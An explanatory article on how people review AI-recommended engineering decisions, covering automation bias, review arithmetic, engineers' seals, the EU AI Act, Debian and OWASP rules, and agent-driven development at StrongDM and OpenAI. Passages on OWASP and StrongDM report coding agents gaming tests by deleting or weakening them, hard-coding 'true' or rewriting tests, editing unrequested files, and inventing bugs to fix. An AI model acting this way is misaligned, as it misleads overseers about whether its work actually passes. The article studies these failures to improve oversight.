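# How people review engineering decisions recommended by AI models

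## What it means to review a model's recommendation

In engineering review, people other than the author examine a technical decision before it takes effect. The decision might be a wiring plan, a code change, the design of a spacecraft or permission to launch it. Until recently the author was nearly always a person. Now it may be a learned model, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The best-known learned models write text and code; others estimate how a part will behave or rank candidate designs. A model-driven recommendation is an engineering decision that such a model proposes, drafts or prepares and that people must approve. The reviewer is the person who examines it before it takes effect.

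### Four kinds of review

A design review takes place at a milestone, before a project moves from one phase to the next. NASA's *Standing Review Board Handbook* (2023) describes an elaborate version. For its larger space projects, the agency convenes a board of specialists from outside the project's chain of command. The project team gives them access to its data 100 days before the review, makes a first formal delivery at 60 days and a final one at 20. Board members hear briefings and can file requests for action on anything that worries them, but their role is advisory. A senior manager, the Decision Authority, weighs their assessment with other information, decides whether the project advances, and signs a memorandum recording the decision. Much of what reaches management is condensed. The board's first written report, for example, is a single page. A programme leader, like the Decision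 Authority, decides for a whole project or product and usually works from summaries of other people's reviews.

Once people have agreed on a design, a change board handles proposals to alter the baseline, which is the agreed description of the product at a given moment. NASA's *Configuration Management*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, assigns this job to a Configuration Control Board. The chair has authority over changes to the project, and each member can commit the team they represent, so the thermal engineering member's approval binds the thermal engineers. NASA counts a change as major if, for instance, it affects safety or cost or requires retrofitting delivered products.

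Code review is lighter and far more frequent. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. An author submits a pull request, a proposed code change that waits for review before it enters the product. One or more colleagues read the changed lines, comment on them, and accept the change, reject it or wait for another round. Approval can combine several judgements. At Google, another engineer has to confirm that the code does what its author claims, an owner of that part of the codebase has to agree that it belongs there, and someone has to approve its readability, though one person may do more than one of these. Chromium's *Code Reviews*, the rules of the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, lets any established contributor join a review but requires approval from the code's owners.

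A release or readiness review determines whether a finished system may go live or fly. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes a team of Launch Coordination Engineers who audit new services against a checklist and sign off on launches they judge safe. A sign-off is a recorded approval by a named person who is accountable for the decision. Google sometimes performs 70 launches in a week, by its own broad definition of a launch, a much faster pace than NASA's 100 days with one project's data.

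At a readiness review in March 2026, mission leaders and the four Artemis II astronauts agreed unanimously to proceed with NASA's flight around the moon, according to KWBU's *Artemis II leaders unanimously vote to move forward with mission in April* (2026). NASA's associate administrator asked for concerns or disagreements, and the participants sat quietly for a while to give people time to speak, but nobody raised any. An outsider cannot tell from that silence how carefully each person had reviewed the mission, and the same is true of most approvals, including those given with one click.

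### Where the model comes in

A model can enter any of these reviews, and it does so in roughly four ways, which leave the reviewer with different jobs.

A model may predict how a design would perform. Engineers use surrogate models, trained on earlier data, to make such estimates without running a full simulation each time. The estimate appears as one figure among many in a design review, and the reviewer has to judge whether the model's training data resemble the case at hand.

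A model may make a recommendation by ranking options. In *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) had engineers choose between pairs of jet engine brackets, the parts that carry an engine's weight during handling. The engineers had to trade strength against weight, and in a later experiment against manufacturing time as well, while a simulated AI model, presented as real, suggested which bracket was better. The researchers had ranked 381 real designs in advance, by repeatedly picking out those that no other remaining design beat on every count, and they controlled when the suggestion would be correct. A ranking like this covers only the options that went into it, so neither the model nor a reviewer who looks only at its list will find a better bracket that nobody has drawn.

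A model may draft the design itself. In *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making*, Gass describes the electrical design of a home heat pump with two outdoor units. An AI tool proposed 12-gauge copper wire, which in this use may generally carry no more than 20 amperes, but the larger unit's label calls for a circuit rated for at least 22. In some answers the tool also proposed single-pole breakers, but equipment on this kind of 240-volt supply needs a two-pole breaker that cuts both live wires together. The designer checked the proposals against the US National Electrical Code and the manufacturer's labels, and corrected them. Gass points out that the arithmetic was correct. The tool had failed to account for some conditions, and such errors are hard to spot even by reading a draft closely, because the draft looks competent.

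The model may instead prepare an action that a person must approve. A coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks with little supervision, writes a change and opens a pull request, but the change takes effect only when a reviewer merges it. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large software company, and 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed.

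### Four outcomes and two rates

A recommendation is right or wrong, and a reviewer either accepts it or stops it by rejecting it, sending it back, or disputing it until someone looks again. A review therefore has four possible outcomes. If the reviewer accepts a right recommendation, the review has only taken some time. If the reviewer stops a wrong one, as the heat pump's designer did, the review has done its job. The reviewer can also stop a right one, as the engineers in the bracket experiments often did. They followed the model's correct suggestions less than the researchers expected and ended up with worse brackets. The fourth outcome, which review exists to prevent, is accepting a wrong recommendation.

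One route to it is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system flags nothing, despite other available evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a designer installs the 12-gauge wire because the tool proposed it. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. The heat pump tool's first answer did not mention that outdoor wiring needs wire rated for wet locations, so a designer who treated that answer as a complete list would have missed the requirement too.

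The best-known case that Kahn and colleagues cite comes from the UK Post Office and did not involve AI. A faulty accounting system showed money missing, and managers believed it despite substantial contrary evidence. As a result, 736 people who ran local branches were wrongfully prosecuted.

Reviewers can miss faults for reasons other than automation bias. A reviewer may distrust the model and check everything, but still miss the fault because they lack the necessary knowledge or the right document. Review fatigue, the loss of care that comes with volume, repetition and time on task, can let through a colleague's mistake as easily as a model's. A warning against trusting the model does little for someone on their fortieth pull request of the day.

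Two rates describe how well reviewers do. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that they stop, and the false challenge rate is the share of correct recommendations that they stop or dispute. Both are needed because a reviewer who stops everything has a perfect catch rate, and one who approves everything never makes a false challenge. Calculating either rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. In engineering design, Nandy and colleagues note, this often remains uncertain until after costly testing or deployment.

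### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company's reviewers check 1,000 recommendations from a model each month. If 4% of the recommendations are wrong, the reviewers' catch rate is 70%, and their false challenge rate is 5%, then they stop 28 of the 40 wrong recommendations and challenge 48 of the 960 correct ones.

| One month, assumed numbers | Accepted | Stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
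| Correct recommendations | 912 | 48 | 960 |
| Wrong recommendations | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 924 | 76 | 1,000 |

The review works well by one measure: 4% of the recommendations were wrong before review, compared with 1.3% (12 of 924) of those that passed it.

Reviewers raised 76 challenges, of which only 28 (37%) were justified. In general, if *w* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false challenge rate, the justified share of challenges is *wc* / (*wc* + (1 − *w*)*f*). Correct recommendations so outnumber wrong ones that even a small false challenge rate produces more mistaken challenges than justified ones.

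So a reviewer who objects in this assumed company is wrong nearly two times in three. Each mistaken objection is visible and slightly embarrassing, because someone has to defend the recommendation while the work waits, and then the reviewer concedes. Justified objections bring no matching reward, because the failure that would have proved the reviewer right never happens. The 12 errors that got through may surface months later, when another team has to deal with them, or never.

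Whether review is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The reviewers made 60 wrong calls (48 false challenges and 12 misses), while a person who approved all 1,000 recommendations unread would have made 40, so review does worse if every mistake counts equally. On the assumed numbers, and leaving aside the reviewers' time, review is worthwhile if approving a wrong recommendation does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a false challenge (48 false challenges divided by 28 wrong recommendations caught). It is doubtful that a clumsy variable name does that much harm, but an undersized wire inside a wall clearly does.

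Reviewers' challenges are also justified less often as the model improves. If the assumed share of wrong recommendations falls from 4% to 1% and the reviewers remain equally accurate, then in every 1,000 recommendations they stop 7 of the 10 wrong ones and challenge about 50 correct ones, so roughly one challenge in eight is justified. The company is safer, but its reviewers' daily experience gives them less reason to speak up. Google's launch engineers report that colleagues tend to sidestep a process that they find too burdensome or of too little value. Reviewers can do this while still taking part in the process, by approving the recommendations.

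### Three views of what the review is worth

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to do. Some hold that a named person must review and sign each important recommendation, because somebody has to be accountable for it. Newman and colleagues report that the software security group OWASP and the Debian operating system project require human review of every pull request. Others hold that human review has become the bottleneck and should give way to written specifications, tests and automated reviewers, which are models or tools that comment on work or approve it. The software company StrongDM tells its coding agents that humans must not review code. Still others would rely on human review only where an organisation has measured it and knows its own figures in place of the 70% and the 5%.

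Much of the disagreement is about facts. Do experienced reviewers notice wrong recommendations, and do they keep noticing them as the volume grows? What does a reviewer need to see to understand a recommendation? Can any procedure lead reviewers to raise more justified challenges without many more unjustified ones? When the model changes, and what reviewers learned about its mistakes last month no longer applies, how can anyone show them what is different?

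## The case for requiring a named person to review and sign

The case for requiring a named signer starts with responsibility. If a balcony falls, people should be able to find out who judged it strong enough, ask that person why, and stop them from judging the next one if the answer is bad. A learned model cannot fill that role because, although it can produce an explanation on request, no court can fine it and no licensing board can bar it from practice.

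Courts can hold a company liable whether or not anyone signed, so the stronger argument for a personal signature is that it changes what happens before an accident. Signers know when they approve a decision that they are responsible for it, whereas a lawsuit against the company may come years later and cost people who had nothing to do with the decision.

The worked example gives a rough idea of how much personal exposure it takes to make a reviewer object. Suppose a reviewer in the assumed company knows only that 4% of the model's recommendations are wrong. Objecting to a correct recommendation causes the reviewer some embarrassment, *k*. Approving a wrong one brings a penalty, *L*, if somebody traces the failure back to the reviewer, which happens with probability *s*. A purely self-interested reviewer objects when 0.04 × *s* × *L* exceeds 0.96 × *k*, that is, when *sL* is more than 24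 times *k*. If people trace half of all errors back to the approver (another assumed number), the penalty has to be 48 times as bad as the embarrassment. If the model improves until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, that figure rises to 198. If the reviewer has a specific worry and puts the chance of an error at 30%, the penalty has to be only about five times as bad.

Without a recorded name, *s* is close to zero and almost no penalty is large enough. A sign-off rule raises *s*, and a licence or a career at stake raises *L*. This explains why supporters of sign-off insist that a signature must have consequences. It doesn't show how large penalties should be, because engineers care about more than their own exposure and too large a penalty would make them stop good work as well.

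They also argue that a person knows things the model does not. In Gass's heat pump case, the tool worked from the manufacturer's electrical ratings. The designer knew that each outdoor unit also fed an indoor unit through its own terminals, so the pair had to be treated as one load. The designer also knew that the two zones had different ratings, so the answer for one did not apply to the other. Software teams have the same problem. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 32% of developers who answered the question said that, at least half the time, AI review gave them incorrect feedback because it lacked unwritten project knowledge.

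This argument is weaker than the first, because people can write unwritten knowledge down. In the same survey, 48% said they had improved their documentation to help AI reviewers. The person whose name is on a change also doesn't always have the knowledge. Of the respondents, 49% said authors were unable to explain or justify a change when asked more often than before they began using AI, and 26% said this happened less often. As models get better access to a project's context, the case for sign-off will rest increasingly on accountability.

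### The engineer's seal

The professional seal is the oldest requirement of this kind in engineering. In the United States, a licensed professional engineer seals the drawings for works such as bridges and public buildings, and may seal only work done under their "responsible charge". The model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which state licensing boards use as a template, defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that an engineer who took no part in the design, and only reviewed documents after others had prepared them, has not been in responsible charge.

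Under that interpretation, the engineer would have to set the requirements, direct the work and make the engineering decisions, using the model as a drafting aid. Even a careful check of a model's finished drawing would not be enough to justify stamping it. The heat pump designer, who questioned the tool's proposals and reworked them against the code, came much closer to meeting this standard than someone who receives a complete wiring plan to approve.

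The society's ethics board applied the duty to AI in its Case 24-02. An engineer used one AI tool to draft a report and another to help prepare design documents for groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but gave the design documents only a cursory review, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge over the design, but it did not object to AI drafting itself. The ethics board's opinions are advisory, and only a state licensing board can take away a licence.

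### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law has a broader rule for AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt. They must also be able to "remain aware" of "automation bias", particularly with systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

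Some supporters of sign-off cite Article 14, which is about whether people can intervene. In general, it does not require anyone to approve each output before it takes effect, or to put a name to it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this requirement for police and border authorities.

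The clause on automation bias is also hard to apply. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the clause, argues that it places most of the responsibility on suppliers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A supplier can put a warning on the screen but has little control over how many cases the customer's reviewers must clear by a deadline, and a reviewer who is aware of automation bias can still approve a wrong recommendation.

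No company has yet had to comply with these duties, which the EU postponed through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into the regulated products that Annex I covers.

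Even then, much engineering work will fall outside the article. Annex III includes AI that serves as a safety component in running road traffic, digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Neither list includes an ordinary pull request. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I so that machinery law would take the lead and the two sets of rules would not overlap.

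### Rules for code

Software has no equivalent of the seal, but some software organizations have written similar rules. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* calls for every AI-generated change to have a human owner who is responsible for its correctness, security and maintenance. A developer must approve the change before it is merged, and that approval means the developer has read and understood it. A comment or approval from an automated reviewer does not count. OWASP also recommends recording who approved each change and which tool and model version produced it.

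Coding agents often edit files that nobody asked them to touch, and reviewers focused on the requested change overlook the other edits. OWASP calls this the most common failure in reviewing agents' work, though it gives no count. Agents also get failing tests to pass by deleting or weakening them. OWASP therefore tells reviewers to open every file and not to approve a change based on its description alone, and it says a person should examine every change to the tests. This guidance is not legally binding.

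In August 2026, Debian's developers voted on contributions made with language models. One of the eight texts on the ballot would have banned them. It needed a three-to-one majority over "none of the above" and lost to it, 257 votes to 144. The winning text of Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI. Under it, contributors should understand, review and test AI-assisted work before they submit it, and they are accountable for the result. This text beat its closest rival, a proposal to ask contributors to disclose substantial use of AI, by 203 votes to 148, and disclosure remains voluntary.

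Debian's resolution is looser than the rule Newman and colleagues attribute to it. It expects the contributor who asked for the AI's output to review it, and does not call for a second reader. Every contribution has a named reviewer, but that person may have been working with the model all afternoon and already believe the change is right.

### What projects and companies do in practice

Some open-source projects have adopted similar rules on their own. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

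Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents said they would not reject a pull request just because AI had written it. Their willingness to review depended on whether the change had a limited scope, a rationale grounded in the project, evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks, a contributor who answered questions, and someone to maintain the code after the merge. They may behave differently on a busy day. Still, the answers suggest that reviewers want an accountable author for their own benefit, because without one they have to work out the reasons for the change themselves.

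Practice inside companies looks laxer. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports on a New Relic survey of US technology companies. Most teams said they often shipped AI-generated code without checking it line by line, and no organisation surveyed banned such code in production. Site reliability and operations engineers reported spending up to a third of their week sorting out and reworking AI output that had reached production unchecked. New Relic sells monitoring software, so it benefits from a finding that review misses faults monitoring would reveal. That interest is less likely to explain why teams said they shipped unchecked code, since they gain nothing by admitting it.

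The best-known report of a company adding a sign-off requirement concerns Amazon. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that, after a series of outages in its retail business, Amazon would require a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon disputed the report's account of the outages, saying that only one had involved an AI tool and none had involved code written by AI. If Amazon is right, the outages are weak evidence about the quality of AI-written code. Neither account covers whether changes failed less often once a senior engineer had to approve them, which matters most to the case for sign-off.

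### A name on a change that nobody read

The main objection is that a signature shows who is accountable for a decision, but not whether that person examined it. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* raises this objection to Debian's resolution, which, in the article's view, relies entirely on human review to address the risks of AI. The article cites an analysis by the security company OX Security of more than 300 code repositories, 50 of which used AI coding tools. Line for line, the models' code was no worse than people's, but there was far more of it, and careful reading was among the first things people gave up. Critics add that requiring a signature may do more to assign blame than to prevent failures.

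Defenders can reply that this describes sign-off done badly. A signer who is accountable for the work has reason to refuse what they cannot examine, and an organisation that takes the signature seriously will give weight to that refusal. Rahman and colleagues' respondents, for example, say they would defer or reject a change that arrives without a rationale or an owner. On this view, the right response to too many recommendations is to send the signer fewer of them, or to send them in smaller pieces with better evidence.

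The reply is convincing for a professional engineer, who can decline to seal a drawing and cite a legal duty. It is much less convincing for a developer whose manager counts merged pull requests. Neither the OWASP guidance nor the Debian resolution gives that developer time to read the code or protection if they say no. Article 26 comes closest, since it requires that reviewers have authority and support, but it will cover few such developers.

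It is harder to answer the objection that somebody must be accountable but may not need to look at every item. Under Debian's resolution, a human should oversee any large automated action and remain accountable for its behaviour and output, which makes that person answerable for a process. A company could likewise make one engineer answerable for the tests, permissions and limits under which its coding agents work, with no one reading individual changes. Accountability alone does not rule this out, so defenders of item-by-item sign-off must also show, by measurement, that a person reading a particular recommendation will notice things the process misses.

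### Approval boards and software delivery

Some evidence from software suggests that requiring more approval can do harm. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group that Google now owns, surveys software professionals about how their organisations build and release software. For its 2019 report, it asked about approval by people outside the team, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager. Organisations that required this approval for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA also found no evidence that it was associated with a lower rate of failed changes, the benefit that such boards are supposed to bring.

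DORA sorts teams into low and high performers using four measures: how often a team releases software, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly the team restores service after a failure, and what share of changes cause a failure that needs fixing. An approval board slows changes down almost by definition, so part of the association with low performance comes from the way DORA defines performance. The finding on failed changes is stronger evidence, but it too comes from one round of questionnaires in which people described their own organisations. Organisations that have had bad outages may be more likely to set up boards. DORA uses statistical models to argue that boards have a causal effect, but this kind of survey cannot rule out the possibility that the outages led to the boards.

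The finding also applies to fewer kinds of sign-off than opponents sometimes suggest. Approval did badly when it came from people far from the work, who usually see a summary and have little chance of spotting a fault in the code. DORA recommended that colleagues review changes during development, supported by automated tests, and a pull request that a teammate reads and approves by name fits that advice. If that result holds for recommendations from AI models, it is a reason not to send every AI-assisted change to a distant manager, but it is not a reason to drop sign-off by a teammate.

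There are good reasons not to apply DORA's finding about approval boards to bridges or aircraft. The software teams that do best on DORA's measures release small changes often and can quickly reverse a bad one, so they learn from failures that do limited harm. Engineers can't undo a bridge deck that way once the concrete has set. A failure rate also counts a brief slowdown and a disaster as one failure each, and a survey of ordinary software teams contains few disasters. The benefit of a board that prevented one fatal accident in ten years would barely show up in such data.

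In the worked example, with its assumed rates, review was worthwhile once approving a wrong recommendation did about 1.7 times as much harm as a false challenge. A web team that can undo a release in minutes may fall below that ratio for many of its changes. An aircraft programme is far above it. NASA's change boards, whose members can each commit the engineers they represent, are closer to the work than the distant committees in DORA's survey. The DORA data cannot show whether these boards catch more faults than a good colleague would.

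## The case for replacing human review with specifications, tests and automated reviewers

Supporters of dropping human review doubt that even a good colleague reviews changes well. The colleague reads a change after its author has made every decision, and has to infer the author's intent from the result. This is slow, and people do it badly when they are tired or hurried. Supporters would have people first write a specification of what the result must do and acceptance tests that show whether it does. Machines would then check each result as many times as necessary.

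In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) makes the fullest version of this argument for software. He lists four goals of code review: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping a team aware of how its code is changing. He argues that coding agents can serve all four at lower cost. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for a useful response. He cites research at Microsoft which concluded that reviewers rarely catch deep errors of logic.

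Monperrus is even more critical of the arrangement in which an agent writes the code and a person must approve it. An agent can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain a fault that only a full test run or a careful trace of the data would reveal. The tests pass, a proper reading would take too long, and the reviewer approves the change. If the reviewer reads everything properly, changes pile up faster as the agents get faster.

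His paper is an argument and reports no new experiment. Its main evidence of what agents can do is SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real issues in open-source projects. The best systems went from resolving under 2% of its tasks to over 70% in about two years. But SWE-bench measures whether an agent can write a patch that passes a project's tests, which is a different skill from noticing that somebody else's patch is wrong when its tests pass.

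The evidence that people review badly comes mostly from quick, informal code review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in the 1970s, which used trained moderators, checklists and meetings. Fagan reported that these inspections found most errors before testing began, and in some cases up to 80%. He was reporting on his own method, and few companies would now pay for it on every change. Still, people may review better than Monperrus allows when they have the time. Kamalı and colleagues would use agents throughout the process but leave the decisions at each gate to people.

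Monperrus would keep more human review than his title suggests. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which the law requires a named person. For other changes, they would step in only if the change crossed a set risk threshold or an agent reported uncertainty.

### StrongDM's rule

StrongDM makes software that manages who has access to a company's systems. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, its chief technology officer, McCarthy (2026), writes that his AI team's rules are that people must not write the code and that it "must not be reviewed by humans". He says that agents working alone on long tasks used to accumulate errors until the product broke, but that long runs began to improve the software with a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in October 2024. The team started work in July 2025, with the rule against handwritten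 code as an experiment.

The experiment made little progress until the team added tests, but an agent can pass a narrow test by making the program return "true" whatever the input, or by rewriting the test to fit the code. So the team wrote "scenarios", which are stories of someone using the product from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. Scenarios stored this way resemble a holdout set in machine learning, the examples that researchers keep out of a model's training to test it fairly.

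Another language model often judges whether a run through a scenario went well. The team uses these judgments to calculate what it calls satisfaction, the share of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user. The score covers only the situations that a person or model thought to include.

The product also works with outside services such as Okta, Jira and Slack. The team had coding agents build imitations of these services, on which it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without hitting the real services' usage limits. Willison visited the three-person team in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations, as he describes in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026). He found it notable that the team was building security software this way, since he would expect unreviewed language model code there last. He also balked at the cost. McCarthy's rule of thumb is that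 a team should spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units by which companies charge for using a model. Willison puts that at about $20,000 a month.

StrongDM's *The Principles* connects these parts in a loop. Agents build something, the scenarios run, and the results go back to the agents, until the held-out scenarios pass and keep passing. The scenarios may become a weaker check as agents fail and retry them, just as a holdout set in machine learning stops being a fair test once researchers have tuned a model against it many times.

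Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that existing law assumes someone looked, when no person reviewed the code, wrote the test that validated it or built the replica on which the test ran. This may overstate the case, since StrongDM says that people define the scenarios and the constraints, although those people have not seen the code that passes the scenarios.

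### A pipeline step by step

A member of the same team explains how others can build such a system in navan.dev's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026). He recommends starting with one narrow, tedious kind of work. His example is a pipeline for fixing bugs:

1. The pipeline turns a bug ticket into a job description. It sets out what should become true, what the agent must not change, how to reproduce the bug, and what will count as proof of a fix.
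2. The agent decides whether the ticket describes a bug worth fixing. Some tickets are really requests for new features.
3. The agent tries to trigger the bug before it changes any code. If it can't, it records what it tried and stops.
4. If the bug appears, the agent edits the code and reruns the reproduction after every edit until the bug no longer occurs.
5. The required checks run. The agent that wrote the code has no way to alter them, and if they fail it may revise its work once or twice.
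6. The job ends in one of four states: a pull request is ready, no change is needed, a person has to answer a question, or the tools failed and the job should run again.

The guide requires that "no change" be an allowed outcome because current models, when told to fix a bug that doesn't exist, will often invent one and fix that. A finished pull request must include the agent's plan, the failing run from before the change, the passing run from after it, and a note of anything still uncertain. A person can then judge whether the change does the right thing without reconstructing it line by line. The author prefers to let obvious changes go through unattended and have risky ones wait for a human, which is looser than his team's published rule.

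Gass's heat pump shows how far this could carry over to other engineering. If someone had entered the 22 amperes from the unit's label, a checker that compared each wire with that rating would always reject 12-gauge wire for the larger unit, however tired the designer was. But if nobody had specified that outdoor wiring needs wire rated for wet locations, the checker would pass the wrong wire as readily as a careless reviewer. The omission error would then be in the specification and affect every job that follows.

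### OpenAI's million lines

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a similar experiment at OpenAI. Starting in late August 2025, a team that began with three engineers built a product in which OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote every line, including the tests. Five months later the product had about a million lines of code, added in roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

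Engineers on the team may review pull requests but don't have to. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, responds to their comments, and repeats this until every agent reviewer approves. It often merges the change itself. Few checks can block a merge because, in Lopopolo's view, when agents produce changes much faster than people can attend to them, mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up too much work. He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible where changes come slowly.

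The engineers have built their standards into their tools. For example, custom checks reject code that breaks the product's fixed structure, and the error messages include instructions for the agent to fix it. The team did this partly because it had found that Codex copies whatever patterns are in the code, including bad ones. At first the team spent every Friday cleaning up. It then wrote its preferences down as rules, and agents now regularly search for violations and propose small corrections.

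All of Lopopolo's figures measure output. He gives no count of the faults that reached users and no comparison with a product whose code people reviewed. The users were mostly OpenAI's own staff, with some outside testers, so failures did little harm. He says nobody yet knows whether a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

Merging agents' work without human review seems to have become less common in public projects. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, sampled merged pull requests written by agents. The share with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, about the rate for human-written ones. For 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only human reviewer was the developer who had given the agent the task, while 21.5% of human-written ones were reviewed only by their author.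 Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

### The cooling of Google's data centres

Google stopped reviewing one kind of model-driven recommendation years before coding agents existed. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built in 2016 to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Data centre managers decided whether to follow each recommendation. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the system cut the energy used for cooling by about 40% while managers made the decisions. In August 2018 Google announced that the system was controlling the cooling directly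 at several sites.

Automated control replaced the recommendations because, according to Packt Hub, carrying them out took too much effort and supervision from the operators. ITWeb, quoting DeepMind, describes the new process. Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system chooses the actions that use the least energy within a set of safety constraints, and the data centre's own control system then verifies them. A person approving each set of actions would have to make 288 decisions a day at every site.

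The main safeguards were limits that engineers set in advance and a second check by separate local equipment. ITOps Times counts eight safety mechanisms in all. Operators still supervise the whole system but don't approve each action.

MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers cool* gives Google's figures for the new phase as a 12% improvement at first and about 30% after nine months. These are hard to compare with the earlier figures because the baselines may differ. Neither set provides evidence that the system saved more energy without the operators' approval than with it, but the change clearly saved the operators time.

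Cooling is unusually well suited to automated checks. The system chooses among a limited set of actions, engineers know which temperatures and pressures are safe, and sensors soon show if something is going wrong. Wiring inside a wall also has to meet fixed rules, but sensors don't check it every five minutes. People may not agree on what counts as success for a new software feature until they see it.

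### What automated reviewers catch

In software, the case for automated review depends heavily on how well machines find faults. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the AI agents' comments proposed an improvement to the code or pointed out a defect. People made such comments too, but 31% of their comments on human-written code asked about its purpose or the reasons behind it. Before suggesting any change, one reviewer asked why the author was removing a mock credential. People were also more likely than the agents to point authors to the project's own conventions.

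Code authors adopted 56.5% of the changes that people suggested, but only 16.6% of those that agents suggested. The researchers examined 383 of the agents' unadopted suggestions. Of these, 29% were incorrect, and 16% were unnecessary or raised a problem the author had already dealt with. For another 24%, the author fixed the code in a different way, so the agent had probably found a real problem.

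The percentages understate the agents' contribution because agents made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673. That works out to about 14,600 adopted suggestions from agents and 14,500 from people. For defects alone, the figures are roughly 5,500 from agents and 330 from people. These counts include only comments with replacement code, which agents write much more often than people do, so they omit many defects that people described in words. Even so, automated reviewers evidently find a good deal that authors think is worth fixing.

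To get that benefit, authors had to sort through suggestions that included about 73,000 they didn't adopt. People did the sorting because they had written nearly all the code that the agents reviewed. In a loop like StrongDM's, a mistaken objection uses some computing time but embarrasses nobody, which removes one of the pressures on reviewers in the worked example. It can still do harm if the coding agent acts on it. In Zhong and colleagues' data, adopted suggestions from agents made the code slightly more complex on average, while those from people made it slightly simpler.

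The study can't show what share of faults reviewers catch, because it records what they wrote and not the faults that everyone missed. McCarthy, Lopopolo and Monperrus don't give that figure for their reviewers either. An author's refusal to follow a suggestion is also weak evidence that the suggestion was wrong, since a bot is easier to ignore than a colleague.

Automated review doesn't seem to have relieved human reviewers much so far. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests, and verifying the AI's findings took work. But Newman and colleagues also cite one mid-sized company where AI review has largely replaced human review, after management told staff to double their output.

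Passing the tests is also weaker evidence of quality than it appears. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench to judge agents' patches that had passed the benchmark's automated grader. The maintainers would have refused to merge about half of them. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor could, so newer agents that can revise may do better.

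Research is a harder case because it often has no test to pass. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents unpublished research questions in two case studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the questions' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they show that an agent can complete a project without producing results that experts accept.

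### When the author and the checker make the same mistakes

Adding more automated reviewers can catch faults that one misses. Monperrus proposes running several agents, possibly on different models, and approving a change only when all of them agree. This helps less if the agents tend to miss the same faults.

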